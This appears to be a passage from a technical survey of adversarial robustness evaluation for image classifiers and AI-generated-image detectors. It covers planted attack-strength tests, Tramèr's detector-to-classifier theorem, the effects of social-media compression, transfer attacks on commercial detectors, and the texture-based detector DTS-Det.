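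A defence with an adversarial-input detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the tester redraws the planted image until the detector accepts it. However, the detector may hardly reject anything on this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the tester plants an image that the detector flags, and the attack has to find an image that both changes the label and triggers the detector. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version.

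### Eleven evaluations out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had broken in their study of adaptive attacks. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, which confirms that the original attacks on them were too weak. The other two were still unbroken, so they show whether the test can predict failures before anyone finds them.

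One of the two had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack, but the attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04 on the test. A bug in the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack when they should have stayed constant. Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

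The other defense was an adversarial-input detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The attack used to measure that accuracy targeted only the classifier, and it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues added feature matching to the attack, which then scored 0.99 on the test and brought robust accuracy below 12%.

Two faulty evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted class instead of the correct class. When the model had already misclassified an image, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't catch this error because the new model always classifies the starting image correctly. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and no adjustment made the test hard enough.

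Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences also failed the test. They found enough adversarial examples to refute the published claims, but stronger attacks probably exist, so a defence's accuracy under these attacks is still an upper limit on its robustness.

All thirteen defences protect ordinary image classifiers, but the test should be easy to apply to an AI-image detector that puts a linear layer on top of CLIP features, since a tester can retrain that layer for each image. AEROBLADE and similar detectors have no such layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of unusual designs to write their own version of the test.

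### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Another check needs only the detector's reported results, not an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that any adversarial-input detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. This classifier is far too slow to run, but its accuracy follows mathematically from the detector's. If it would be much better than any known classifier, the detector is probably less robust than reported.

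Let D be a classifier together with its adversarial-input detector. Given an image, D either outputs a class or rejects the image. D is robust at distance ε on an image x with correct class y if two conditions hold:

- D gives the unaltered x the class y.
- For every image within ε of x, D either outputs y or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a trivial defence that rejects everything.

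The new classifier C works as follows on an input x̂, which someone may have altered:

1. Run D on x̂. If D outputs a class, output that class.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and output the class D gives it. If there is none, output a random class.

The claim is that if D is robust at ε on x, then C gives the correct class y for every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

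**If D accepts x̂,** C outputs D's answer. That answer must be y, because x̂ is within ε/2 of x and D can only output y or reject within ε of x.

**If D rejects x̂,** the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x by the first condition. C doesn't know which image is x, but it doesn't need to. Suppose that the search stops at a different accepted image, x′. By the triangle inequality,

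d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is within ε of the original, where D can only output y or reject. D accepted x′, so its class is y. Whichever accepted image the search finds first, C outputs the correct class. ∎

So C's accuracy under attack at ε/2 is at least as high as D's at ε. C is also at least as accurate as D on unaltered images, because it copies every answer D gives.

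### The proof at 8/255

In this example, D is robust at 8/255, and one pixel has the value 120 in the original image. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises it to 124, and D rejects the image. C then searches values from 120 to 128. This range includes the original 120, and every value in it is within 8 of 120, so D can't give a wrong class to any image it accepts in the search.

The argument fails if the attacker is allowed to use the full 8/255. The pixel can then reach 128, and C searches from 124 to 132. The original value, 120, is no longer in that range, and 132 is 12 away from it, too far for D's robustness to guarantee anything.

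The search makes C impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can take nine levels within a distance of 4, which gives about 10^2,931 images to check.

Tramèr illustrates the result with two fictitious defences on CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B, which may reject images, has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Researchers would doubt A, because the best classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255 when Tramèr wrote. By the theorem, B's result implies a slow classifier with A's accuracy, even though B sounds more believable because rejecting an image seems easier than classifying it.

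Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power, but concedes that nobody knows for certain whether a classifier with unlimited computing time could beat all practical ones. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the shortfall appears only on new images. C does all its extra computing when it classifies an image, and it learns from no data beyond D's training data.

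Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different class to any image within ε/2 of it. An altered image up to ε from the original would fool this detector only if the classifier gave the same wrong class to every image within ε/2 of the altered one. But the midpoint between the two images is also within ε/2 of the original, so the robust classifier gives it the correct class.

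### What fourteen published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Some papers gave only error rates, so he estimated their robust accuracy with

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + error on unaltered images).

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected 20% of ordinary images and missed 19% of attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4, and its classifier misclassified 5% of unaltered images. Together, these error rates would give it a robust accuracy of at least 56% at that distance. The best known classifier had a robust accuracy of only 10% at a distance of 2.

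For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier was better than the best known classifier. The table shows some of the results for limits on each pixel value. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Images | Detector's budget | Accuracy implied at half the budget | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
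| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Two of the 12 cases are close, with implied accuracies of 43% against 36% and 7% against 5%. Many of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case.

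A plausible result can also be wrong. The Odds are Odd, in the second row, is the noise-based detector whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% with feature matching. The theorem gave no reason to doubt its reported result, because the implied accuracy of 66% was well within what classifiers could do.

Certified defences provide a cleaner test of the factor of two, because a proof of robustness doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier that Tramèr examined had a proven accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

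### Comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison. In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% on unaltered images, after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. Another model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that uses BPDA for its unusual activation functions lowers this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists this model as the most robust because its comparison uses only AutoAttack scores. Even leaderboard figures can therefore be too high if nobody has adapted the attack to the model.

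On ImageNet, the best classifiers in Bunzel's survey have about 64% accuracy at 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images.

Most of the large claims in the table still imply higher robust accuracy than the best classifiers have reached. The CIFAR-10 detector tested at 20/255 implies 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best leaderboard model has 73.71% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The one tested at 4/255 implies 96% under attack, more than any robust model on the leaderboard reaches even without an attack. The ImageNet detector tested at 10/255 implies 76% at 5/255, also above Wang's result. But the 68% implied at 1/255 on ImageNet is now plausible, since Wang's model exceeds it at 4/255, so whether the theorem gives reason to doubt a detector can change as classifiers improve.

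*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network to check a classifier's answers and attacks both networks together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also got past the check. Combined with a false positive rate of 5.6% and a clean error of 7%, this implies an accuracy of at least 30% at 4/255, which classifiers easily exceed. Three attacks gave almost the same result, but their agreement is limited evidence because all three end in a similar gradient search. An attack limited by Euclidean distance got past the check 96% of the time.

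*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) makes a bolder claim. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, its detector raises the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 55.88% to 83.08%, and that of a much weaker one from 6.84% to 77.44%. By the theorem, the second result implies that a network with almost no robustness, plus a detector that needs little compute, contains enough information for a classifier with 77% robust accuracy at half the perturbation budget. That would be remarkable, so the paper's attack is a good candidate for the planted test.

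A 100% detection rate is not necessarily suspicious. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider Tramèr's construction too computationally demanding to deploy and instead reject images for which the classifier scores its top class only slightly above the next. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attacked image within the perturbation budget, and the researchers could prove the rejection for 62–82% of them. But at a Euclidean distance of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of ordinary images. Tramèr's definition counts these rejections as errors, so the robust accuracy is at most 6.4%. Adversarially training the network cut the false positive rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

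### Why the theorem doesn't bound real-or-fake detectors

The theorem concerns systems that can reject an image. An ordinary AI-image detector must label every image real or fake, so it is already a classifier, and the theorem's construction would give the same labels. If the detector is robust at 8/255, the theorem therefore implies nothing new at 4/255 that a tester could check.

The theorem does apply if the AI-image detector may answer "unsure", or if an adversarial-input detector screens its images first. The proof treats each image separately, so it also holds when the attacker alters only fakes. If such a system never labels a fake "real" after a change of up to 8/255, and correctly labels unaltered fakes and photographs (counting "unsure" as an error), it can be turned into a slow two-way detector that catches every fake after changes of up to 4/255 and still recognises the photographs.

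To apply the theorem, a tester needs the system's false positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, because an AUROC alone doesn't give a useful bound. The measure used to limit the attacker must also obey the triangle inequality. Pixel-value change and Euclidean distance do, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, does not. The tester also needs a trustworthy record for real-or-fake classifiers at half the budget. RobustBench can't supply one because its models classify images by subject, not by whether they are real.

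## Repeating the test with unknown detectors and compressed images

The checks in the previous section suit a tester who has the detector's weights and can give the detector the altered file directly. A forger rarely has the weights of the detector that will examine a picture. Social networks also shrink and compress pictures, so the file a fact-checker downloads differs from the one the forger uploaded.

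A laboratory score can therefore underestimate a detector's performance in practice, because a perturbation computed with full access may not fool an unfamiliar detector or survive compression. It can also overestimate performance, because compression destroys traces that the detector relies on, and a forger can design the perturbation to survive compression.

### What platforms do to a picture

JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Lower quality settings round more coarsely, and faint, fine patterns disappear first. Adversarial perturbations and the traces that image generators leave are often patterns like this.

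Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, uploaded 60,000 images each to Facebook, X and Telegram and measured how the networks compressed and resized them. X compressed images at a JPEG quality of 87 and Telegram at 85, while Facebook's quality varied between 61 and 92. Facebook also shrank images wider than 720 pixels, but X left images of up to 768 × 768 pixels untouched.

One detector in the study, NPR, relies on relationships between neighbouring pixels. It caught 100% of Stable Diffusion XL images before sharing and 21% after Facebook had processed them. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, which are small enough that X does not alter them, it caught 43% both before and after sharing on X. A CLIP-based detector whose training included compressed images lost only two points on the Stable Diffusion XL images from Facebook. Another CLIP-based detector, trained without compressed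 images, fell from catching 93% of StyleGAN2 faces to 2%, so CLIP features do not guarantee robustness.

*Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) describes how viral images circulate as near-duplicates that lose quality with each repost. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues sent images through eight platforms, two to six times each. Afterwards, 14 of 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. The share caught by one detector fell by 97 percentage points, though a few detectors barely changed.

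Such losses are avoidable. The detector in *HEDGE* (2026) kept a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on real and fake images) above 97.9% when images were compressed to JPEG quality 40, shrunk to half size or strongly blurred. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in the contest described in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, applied one to five random distortions in a row to half of the test images. Neither test included perturbations computed to fool the detectors, so neither measures how well a detector withstands a forger's deliberate attack.

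### Four detectors, five attacks and two levels of processing

The 2026 version of the study by Mavali and colleagues, presented at a security conference in July, combines the two problems. It covers four detectors: a ResNet-50 without early downsampling, a ConvNeXt, and two CLIP-based detectors called UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP. All four designs also appear in RAID's ensemble.

The 1,500 test images come in equal parts from three datasets. Synthbuster supplied uncompressed photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. Chameleon supplied photographs from online collections and generated images that people had mistaken for real ones. The third set paired images from OpenAI's GPT-4o with Synthbuster's photographs.

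Mavali and colleagues altered both real and generated images, with a budget of 8/255 for every attack:

- PGD on a single surrogate.
- PGD on an ensemble of the three detectors other than the target.
- The Diverse Input attack, which is the same ensemble attack with random changes to the image, such as resizing, in every round.
- A universal perturbation, one pattern that the attacker adds to every image.
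- An attack that estimates gradients from queries to the target.

They then processed the images at two levels. Medium processing shrinks an image to 75% of its size and compresses it at JPEG quality 50. Heavy processing blurs the image, halves its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds random noise. They describe the medium level as typical of social media, but quality 50 is below anything Dell'Anna and colleagues measured for a single upload, so the medium level is a fairly demanding test of whether a perturbation survives.

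The table shows AUROC averaged over the four detectors and three datasets.

| Attack | No processing | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD on one surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| PGD on an ensemble | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Diverse Input | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |
| Queries | 0.738 | 0.657 | 0.571 |

The paper isn't consistent about these numbers. Averaging its separate results for each dataset gives weaker attacks, with 0.02, 0.09 and 0.44 across the three columns for Diverse Input and 0.14, 0.43 and 0.54 for the plain ensemble. In both versions, the order of the attacks is the same at every processing level, and Diverse Input still reverses the ranking of real and fake images almost completely after medium processing. How much of its effect survives heavy processing is less certain.

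### Why one surrogate is not enough

PGD on one surrogate exploits that model's sensitivities, so it usually transferred best to detectors of a similar design, as in RAID. UnivFD's AUROC was 0.914 on clean images. It fell to 0.180 on PGD images computed against DRCT-CLIP, the other CLIP-based detector, but only to 0.805 on those computed against the ConvNeXt.

Attacks can also transfer in only one direction. Images made against the ResNet-50 brought the ConvNeXt down to 0.007, while images made against the ConvNeXt left the ResNet-50 at 0.764. Longer attacks didn't help, as the average AUROC of the targets changed by 0.002 when Mavali and colleagues ran PGD for 20 rounds instead of 5.

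The Diverse Input attack changes the gradient that PGD follows in each round to

g = (1/M) · Σₘ ∇Lₘ( T(x′), y ),

where M is the number of surrogates, Lₘ is the loss of surrogate m, and T is a random transformation that the attack draws afresh in every round. The average favours changes that harm several surrogates over changes that harm only one. The transformation makes the attack abandon patterns that work only if every pixel stays exactly where it was. What remains is more likely to fool a detector that the attacker has never seen, and also more likely to survive a platform's resizing.

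De Rosa and colleagues found that perturbations from attacks with random resizing had more of their energy at low frequencies than ordinary PGD perturbations. They interpret this as helping the perturbations withstand processing that erases fine detail.

Eddoubi and colleagues expect an attack built to resist image transformations to transfer less well to unseen detectors. Mavali and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least for resizing, because the Diverse Input attack transferred best and also survived processing best.

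The near-zero scores probably overstate what an outsider can achieve against an arbitrary detector. All four detectors were trained on the same collection of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, so the surrogates shared the target's training data even when their architectures differed. RAID's more varied held-out ensemble reduced AUROC by about 71% on average at the same budget.

### Separating the attack from the compression

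Processing damages both the perturbation and the traces that the detector needs, as Demchenko and colleagues found for reconstruction-based detectors. PGD on one surrogate became less effective after medium processing because the damage to the perturbation mattered more. After the query attack, the detectors did worse with each level of processing because there was little perturbation to remove and the traces kept disappearing.

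To separate the effect of an attack from the effect of processing, a tester needs scores on clean images, processed images, attacked images, and images that were attacked and then processed. The attack's contribution is the difference between the second and fourth scores. The average AUROC was 0.875 on clean images, 0.666 on heavily processed images, and 0.282 on images attacked with Diverse Input and then heavily processed. The attack therefore accounts for 0.384 of the total drop of 0.593.

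Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. Heavy processing without any attack lowered the ConvNeXt from 0.856 to 0.468 and the ResNet-50 from 0.854 to 0.559, which left neither of much use. UnivFD fell only from 0.914 to 0.897. But it fell to 0.001 under the Diverse Input attack on unprocessed images, so a detector can be almost immune to compression and still have no resistance to an attacker.

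### JPEG compression in RAID

Eddoubi and colleagues saved RAID's images as lossless PNG files and did not design the perturbations to survive processing. In an appendix, they compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75 and scored them again. The table shows the share of clean AUROC that the held-out ensemble attack removed.

| Target detector | 8/255 | 8/255, then JPEG | 32/255 | 32/255, then JPEG |
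|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.8% | 47.5% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 without early downsampling | 73.4% | 55.2% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 61.0% | 54.6% | 83.0% | 59.0% |
| CLIP, final features | 75.3% | 21.4% | 88.9% | 65.2% |
| CLIP, intermediate layers | 89.1% | 49.3% | 98.5% | 84.7% |
| CLIP, trained on reconstructed images | 93.6% | 29.1% | 98.6% | 69.1% |
| Patch-based ResNet-50 | 48.3% | 50.6% | 61.5% | 64.2% |

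Compression helped the CLIP-based detectors most. A likely reason is that it damages the perturbation but reduces these detectors' own performance only a little. UnivFD showed the same pattern in Mavali and colleagues' test, where medium processing raised its AUROC from 0.000 to 0.515 after the plain ensemble attack.

RAID doesn't report the detectors' AUROC on clean images after JPEG compression. Eddoubi and colleagues measured every drop from the AUROC on clean, uncompressed images, so the JPEG columns also include any harm from compression alone. This probably explains why the attack on the patch-based detector looks slightly stronger after JPEG.

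They also shrank the attacked images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again. This cut the attack's success rate at 16/255 to between 3.2% and 60.9%, but it also removes most of the picture's content. A horizontal flip changed the success rate by at most 7.9 points.

### Attacks that plan for compression

A forger who expects compression can include it in the attack. Expectation over transformation, the averaging method used to attack randomised defences, can average over the platform's processing instead of the defence's random choices. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, averaged PGD's gradient over random resizing, JPEG-style compression and screenshot-like distortions. They changed only a strip covering 22% of the image's height, like a meme's caption band, with a budget of 16/255.

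In the study, a CLIP-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.705. However, a second table for what should be the same test gives 0.938, which is close to the 0.923 reported for a universal perturbation, so one table may describe the wrong attack. The attack also used the detector's weights, and the study did not compare it with an attack that ignores processing. The study therefore supports only the claim that someone with full access to a detector can fool it even after the image is compressed, by changing less than a quarter of the picture.

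### Why the budget doesn't rank attacks

Mavali and colleagues combined five measures of image distortion, including SSIM and LPIPS, into a quality score from 0 to 100, where 100 means the altered image is closest to the original. They compared it with the share of AUROC that each attack removed at 8/255 before any processing. (These shares come from a separate calculation and differ somewhat from what the main results imply.)

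| Attack at 8/255 | Quality score | AUROC removed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 81.8 | 11.4% |
| PGD on an ensemble | 59.3 | 95.0% |
| PGD on one surrogate | 58.1 | 54.2% |
| Universal perturbation | 55.1 | 76.4% |
| Diverse Input | 40.7 | 98.0% |

All five attacks have the same budget, but the damage they do ranges from 11% to 98%. The ensemble attack reduced AUROC far more than PGD on one surrogate did, and distorted the images about as much. Diverse Input did three points more damage than the ensemble but lowered image quality considerably, so a forger might not find it worthwhile unless the image has to survive compression.

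They then repeated the comparison at perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Image quality fell sharply as the budget grew, but success rose much less for every attack except the universal perturbation. They conclude that the choice of optimisation method matters more than the budget.

"Robust at 16/255" can be a weaker claim than "robust at 4/255" if the first was tested with PGD on one unrelated surrogate and the second with an attack on an ensemble of surrogates. The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change each pixel, but attacks with the same budget can differ in strength. Comparing budgets is still fair when the attack method is the same.

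The finding may not generalise, for two reasons. The ensemble attacks had already reduced AUROC almost to zero at 8/255, so a larger budget could add little. The budget also matters more when images are compressed. Between 8/255 and 32/255, the average success rate of RAID's held-out attack rises by 18 percentage points without JPEG compression and by 31 points with it (from 44% to 75%). A forger whose images will be compressed by a platform therefore has more reason to accept visible damage.

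### Commercial detectors

HIVE is a closed commercial service, so attackers don't know its architecture or training data. Mavali and colleagues ran Diverse Input against all four of their detectors together and submitted 200 of the resulting images through HIVE's free web page, 100 each from Synthbuster and Chameleon. The sample was small because the page limits use.

HIVE's AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.766 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. At 4/255, it fell to 0.868, and the share of fakes caught at a 5% false positive rate dropped from 99% to 62%. HIVE still withstood the attack much better than the academic detectors. The HIVE team confirmed the results.

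On Chameleon, at HIVE's suggested threshold of 0.9, doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised HIVE's accuracy on fakes from 72% to 82% but lowered its accuracy on real images from 82% to 69.4%.

Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong adversarial noise resembles the traces of image generation. The perturbation would then have two effects. The pattern that fooled the surrogates would push fakes towards "real" and photographs towards "generated", while the unnatural noise, which grows with the budget, would push every image towards "generated". These effects would add up on photographs and partly cancel on fakes.

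The explanation is plausible but rests on few images. If half of the 100 Chameleon images were fakes, as the percentages suggest, the recovery from 72% to 82% is five images. Submitting photographs with random noise of the same magnitude would test the explanation. If HIVE flagged those too, noise alone could cause false alarms.

Whatever the cause, HIVE's better result on fakes at 8/255 does not show that it is robust. An attacker allowed perturbations that large can still use weaker ones, which get 28% of the fakes through rather than 18%. Someone who wants to discredit genuine photographs would choose the stronger perturbations.

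Eddoubi and colleagues ran a smaller test on HIVE and Sightengine, another commercial service, using 50 real images and 50 fakes, with each fake in a clean version and an attacked RAID version. At a threshold of 0.5, both services recognised all the real images. Sightengine caught 66% of the clean fakes and none of the attacked ones. HIVE caught 60% of the clean fakes and 44% of the attacked ones, a difference of eight images.

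HIVE scored 60% on clean fakes, far below its near-perfect results in the other study. RAID's small crops, with compression matched to web images, are probably harder to classify. Eddoubi and colleagues don't state which perturbation budget they used, so the results can't be plotted against it.

They also show that an attacker may need only one public detector. In 2023, a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread online and briefly moved the stock market. Sightengine rated it fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation computed only on the ResNet-50 without early downsampling, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence.

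## Testing whether texture features make a detector harder to fool

Attacks often transfer poorly between detectors that use different features, so a developer might look for features that are hard to attack. One candidate is fine texture, the faint pixel patterns a generator leaves in its pictures regardless of what they show.

### The argument for texture and the main objection

If the generated pictures in the training data mostly show fantasy landscapes and the photographs mostly show streets, a detector that uses semantic features can score well just by learning to recognise landscapes. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) therefore recommends prioritising evidence that doesn't depend on content.

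If a perturbation works by changing how a model represents an image's content, evidence that doesn't depend on content should survive it. *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, the paper on the detector DTS-Det, draws this conclusion from its RAID results and says that texture evidence "reduces the model's reliance on vulnerable semantic cues".

But texture is faint, so a small budget may be enough to overwrite it. Suppose a generator adds a fixed pattern t to every picture, raising half of the pixel values by 1 level and lowering the rest by 1. A detector removes the content, which leaves a residual r, and measures how well r matches the pattern over all n values:

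s = (1/n) · Σᵢ tᵢrᵢ, where each tᵢ is +1 or −1.

The score s is about 1 for a generated picture and about 0 for a photograph. An attacker can bring s to 0 by subtracting the pattern, which changes each value by at most one level (1/255). Moving every value up or down by 8 levels at random typically shifts s by 8/√n, or about 0.02 for a 256 × 256 colour image, because random changes nearly cancel out. The detector therefore withstands random noise eight times as strong as the targeted change that defeats it.

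Real detectors are more complicated than the toy case, and an attacker without the weights doesn't know the pattern. The toy case suggests that texture could help against transfer attacks while giving no protection against an attacker who has the weights.

Texture also changes in ordinary use. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) points out that a generator's fingerprint shifts with every release and that resizing and compression weaken it. In *Fixed-Threshold Evaluation of a Hybrid CNN-ViT for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), JPEG compression at quality 60 cut the accuracy of a CNN that uses local traces from 93.3% to 61.5% on photographic images. A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image, still reached 88.4%. The comparison did not include attacks on either model.

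### How DTS-Det uses texture

DTS-Det's developers borrowed a method from camera forensics. Small irregularities in a camera's sensor leave the same pattern in all its photographs, and combining many photographs cancels out their content and leaves the pattern. The developers averaged 5,000 pictures from each of 14 generators and found a different pattern for each, often periodic or symmetric. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion had similar patterns.

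They then compared the texture of single pictures with these patterns. A picture usually matched its own generator best, and generators with related architectures matched each other more than unrelated ones did. A detector that memorised the patterns could miss a new generator, so DTS-Det instead models how texture in one part of a picture relates to texture elsewhere. It processes an image as follows:

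1. A wavelet transform splits the image into a coarse version and several bands of fine detail. DTS-Det discards the coarse version, which holds most of the content.
2. Around each value in the detail bands, it measures the local variance in windows of four sizes and keeps the smallest result, ν. It multiplies the value by ν / (ν + σ²), where σ is an assumed noise level.
3. Reversing the transform gives the texture trace, an image of the remaining fine detail.
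4. A network called SegFormer turns the trace into one number per image patch. These numbers form a list, m.
5. DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, uses m in its last two layers when it combines information from different patches.
6. SigLIP2, a model pretrained on images and text, processes the original image separately. A final linear layer combines the outputs of DINOv3 and SigLIP2 into a probability that the image is generated.

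In step 5, DINOv3 computes how much each patch contributes to the others with

weights = softmax( QKᵀ/√d + λm ).

The first term is the usual attention score, which compares patches using two learned vectors for each patch, Q and K, of length d. The second term is the texture bias, scaled by a learned strength λ. If three patches have equal scores, each gets a weight of 33%. If the texture bias adds 1 to the score of one patch, its weight rises to 58% and the other two fall to 21% each.

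Texture therefore affects which patches count most in DINOv3's output, but the final layer can't weigh it as a separate feature. This makes it hard to attribute DTS-Det's results to texture alone.

The developers tested how much texture contributes by training simpler versions of the detector on ConImageGen, their own collection of 364,000 images. Half are real, and the rest come from 13 generators that either make new pictures or edit existing ones. The table shows accuracy.

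| Version | ConImageGen | Unaltered RAID images |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 only | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| DINOv3 only | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv3 | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Full DTS-Det | 99.6% | 94.1% |

Adding the texture bias clearly helped, especially on images from an unfamiliar source. But no version uses texture alone, so the comparison can't show how accurate or fragile the texture evidence is by itself. There is also no version with an attention bias computed from something other than texture, so part of the gain could come from adding another trainable network.

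### DTS-Det's accuracy on RAID's attacked images

DTS-Det was 88.1% accurate at a perturbation budget of 8/255, 78.4% at 16/255 and 81.6% at 32/255. At the largest budget, the best competing detector was 15.3 points behind, at about 66%. UnivFD, which adds a linear classifier to CLIP, fell from 76.9% on unaltered images to 69.8% at 8/255 and 52.1% at 16/255, close to guessing. SigLIP2 combined with DINOv3 also became much less accurate, though the paper gives its accuracy on unaltered images as 63.2% in one place and 73.2% in another.

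These comparisons may overstate how much texture features help. RAID's attack ensemble includes a version of UnivFD, so the attack was partly computed on the CLIP model that UnivFD uses, but it used nothing from DTS-Det. A better comparison is with the two simple DINOv2 classifiers that Eddoubi and colleagues tested, which have no texture module and lost only 13–15% of their AUROC at 16/255. DTS-Det uses DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, so part of its resistance may come from using a model family that RAID's ensemble doesn't contain.

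The abstract calls these figures "detection rates", but they are accuracies over real and generated images together. If the real images were unaltered and DTS-Det classified 95% of them correctly, it would have caught only about 62% of the attacked fakes at 16/255.

The paper also calls the RAID attack adaptive, although that attack targets other detectors. The paper's threat model is more careful. It limits the attacker to transferred images and puts white-box and fully adaptive attacks out of scope.

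A separate test ran generated pictures through a generator again, which can rewrite their fine texture. DTS-Det kept an accuracy of 95.2%, while NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels, fell from 79.7% to 50.2%. This supports the idea that relations between textures last longer than specific traces. However, the second pass probably adds the generator's own texture, so the pictures may still look generated, whereas a forger needs them to look like photographs.

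### Why accuracy rose at the largest budget

DTS-Det's accuracy rose by 3.2 points when the budget increased from 16/255 to 32/255. With about 2,000 images per budget, that is roughly 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be chance. The images at the larger budget aren't weaker in general, because all nine detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues tested outside their ensemble did worse at 32/255 than at 16/255. This matters because accuracy that rises with the budget usually means the attack is weak.

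One hypothesis is that DTS-Det scores strong noise itself as generated, which may also be why HIVE caught more fakes at a larger budget. The formula in step 2 makes this plausible because it suppresses faint detail but lets a strong perturbation through almost unchanged. If σ is 5 levels, it multiplies detail that varies by about 2 levels by 0.14, detail that varies by 8 levels by 0.72, and detail that varies by 32 levels by 0.98. The texture trace of an image attacked at 32/255 may therefore consist largely of the perturbation. The developers trained DTS-Det on clean images, which contain no such perturbation. If the network scores such a trace as generated, a stronger attack makes fakes easier to catch.

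This explanation holds only if the real images in the test were unaltered. If they carried the same noise, DTS-Det would flag more of them too, which would largely cancel the gain on fakes. The paper describes the test set as 1,000 adversarial examples and "their corresponding 1K real images". This suggests that the real images are unaltered photographs, but it isn't certain, because a fifth of RAID's adversarial images are altered photographs.

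The F1 score on unaltered RAID images adds to the doubt about the make-up of the test sets. F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of images it flags that are fake. A detector with 94.1% accuracy on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real images would have an F1 of at least 93.7%, but the paper reports 91.9%. The two classes may have had different sizes, or the reported F1 may be an average over generators.

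A tester could check the noise hypothesis by adding random noise of up to 32 levels to real photographs. If DTS-Det flags many of them, its 81.6% partly reflects a tendency to flag noise, and it may wrongly flag real photographs that are grainy.

### RAID's detector with 9 × 9 patches

The most direct test of the texture claim is a detector that can't use the overall content of an image. Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) built one called LaDeDa in *Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World*. It scores patches of 9 × 9 pixels and averages the scores. They replaced the 3 × 3 filters of a ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters to keep the network from combining information over larger areas.

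LaDeDa, the patch-based detector in RAID's ensemble, lost the least AUROC on transferred adversarial images. At 16/255, the attack computed on the other six detectors removed 54.7% of its AUROC, compared with 73.5–97.6% for the rest. It was also the most resistant on images from eleven additional generators.

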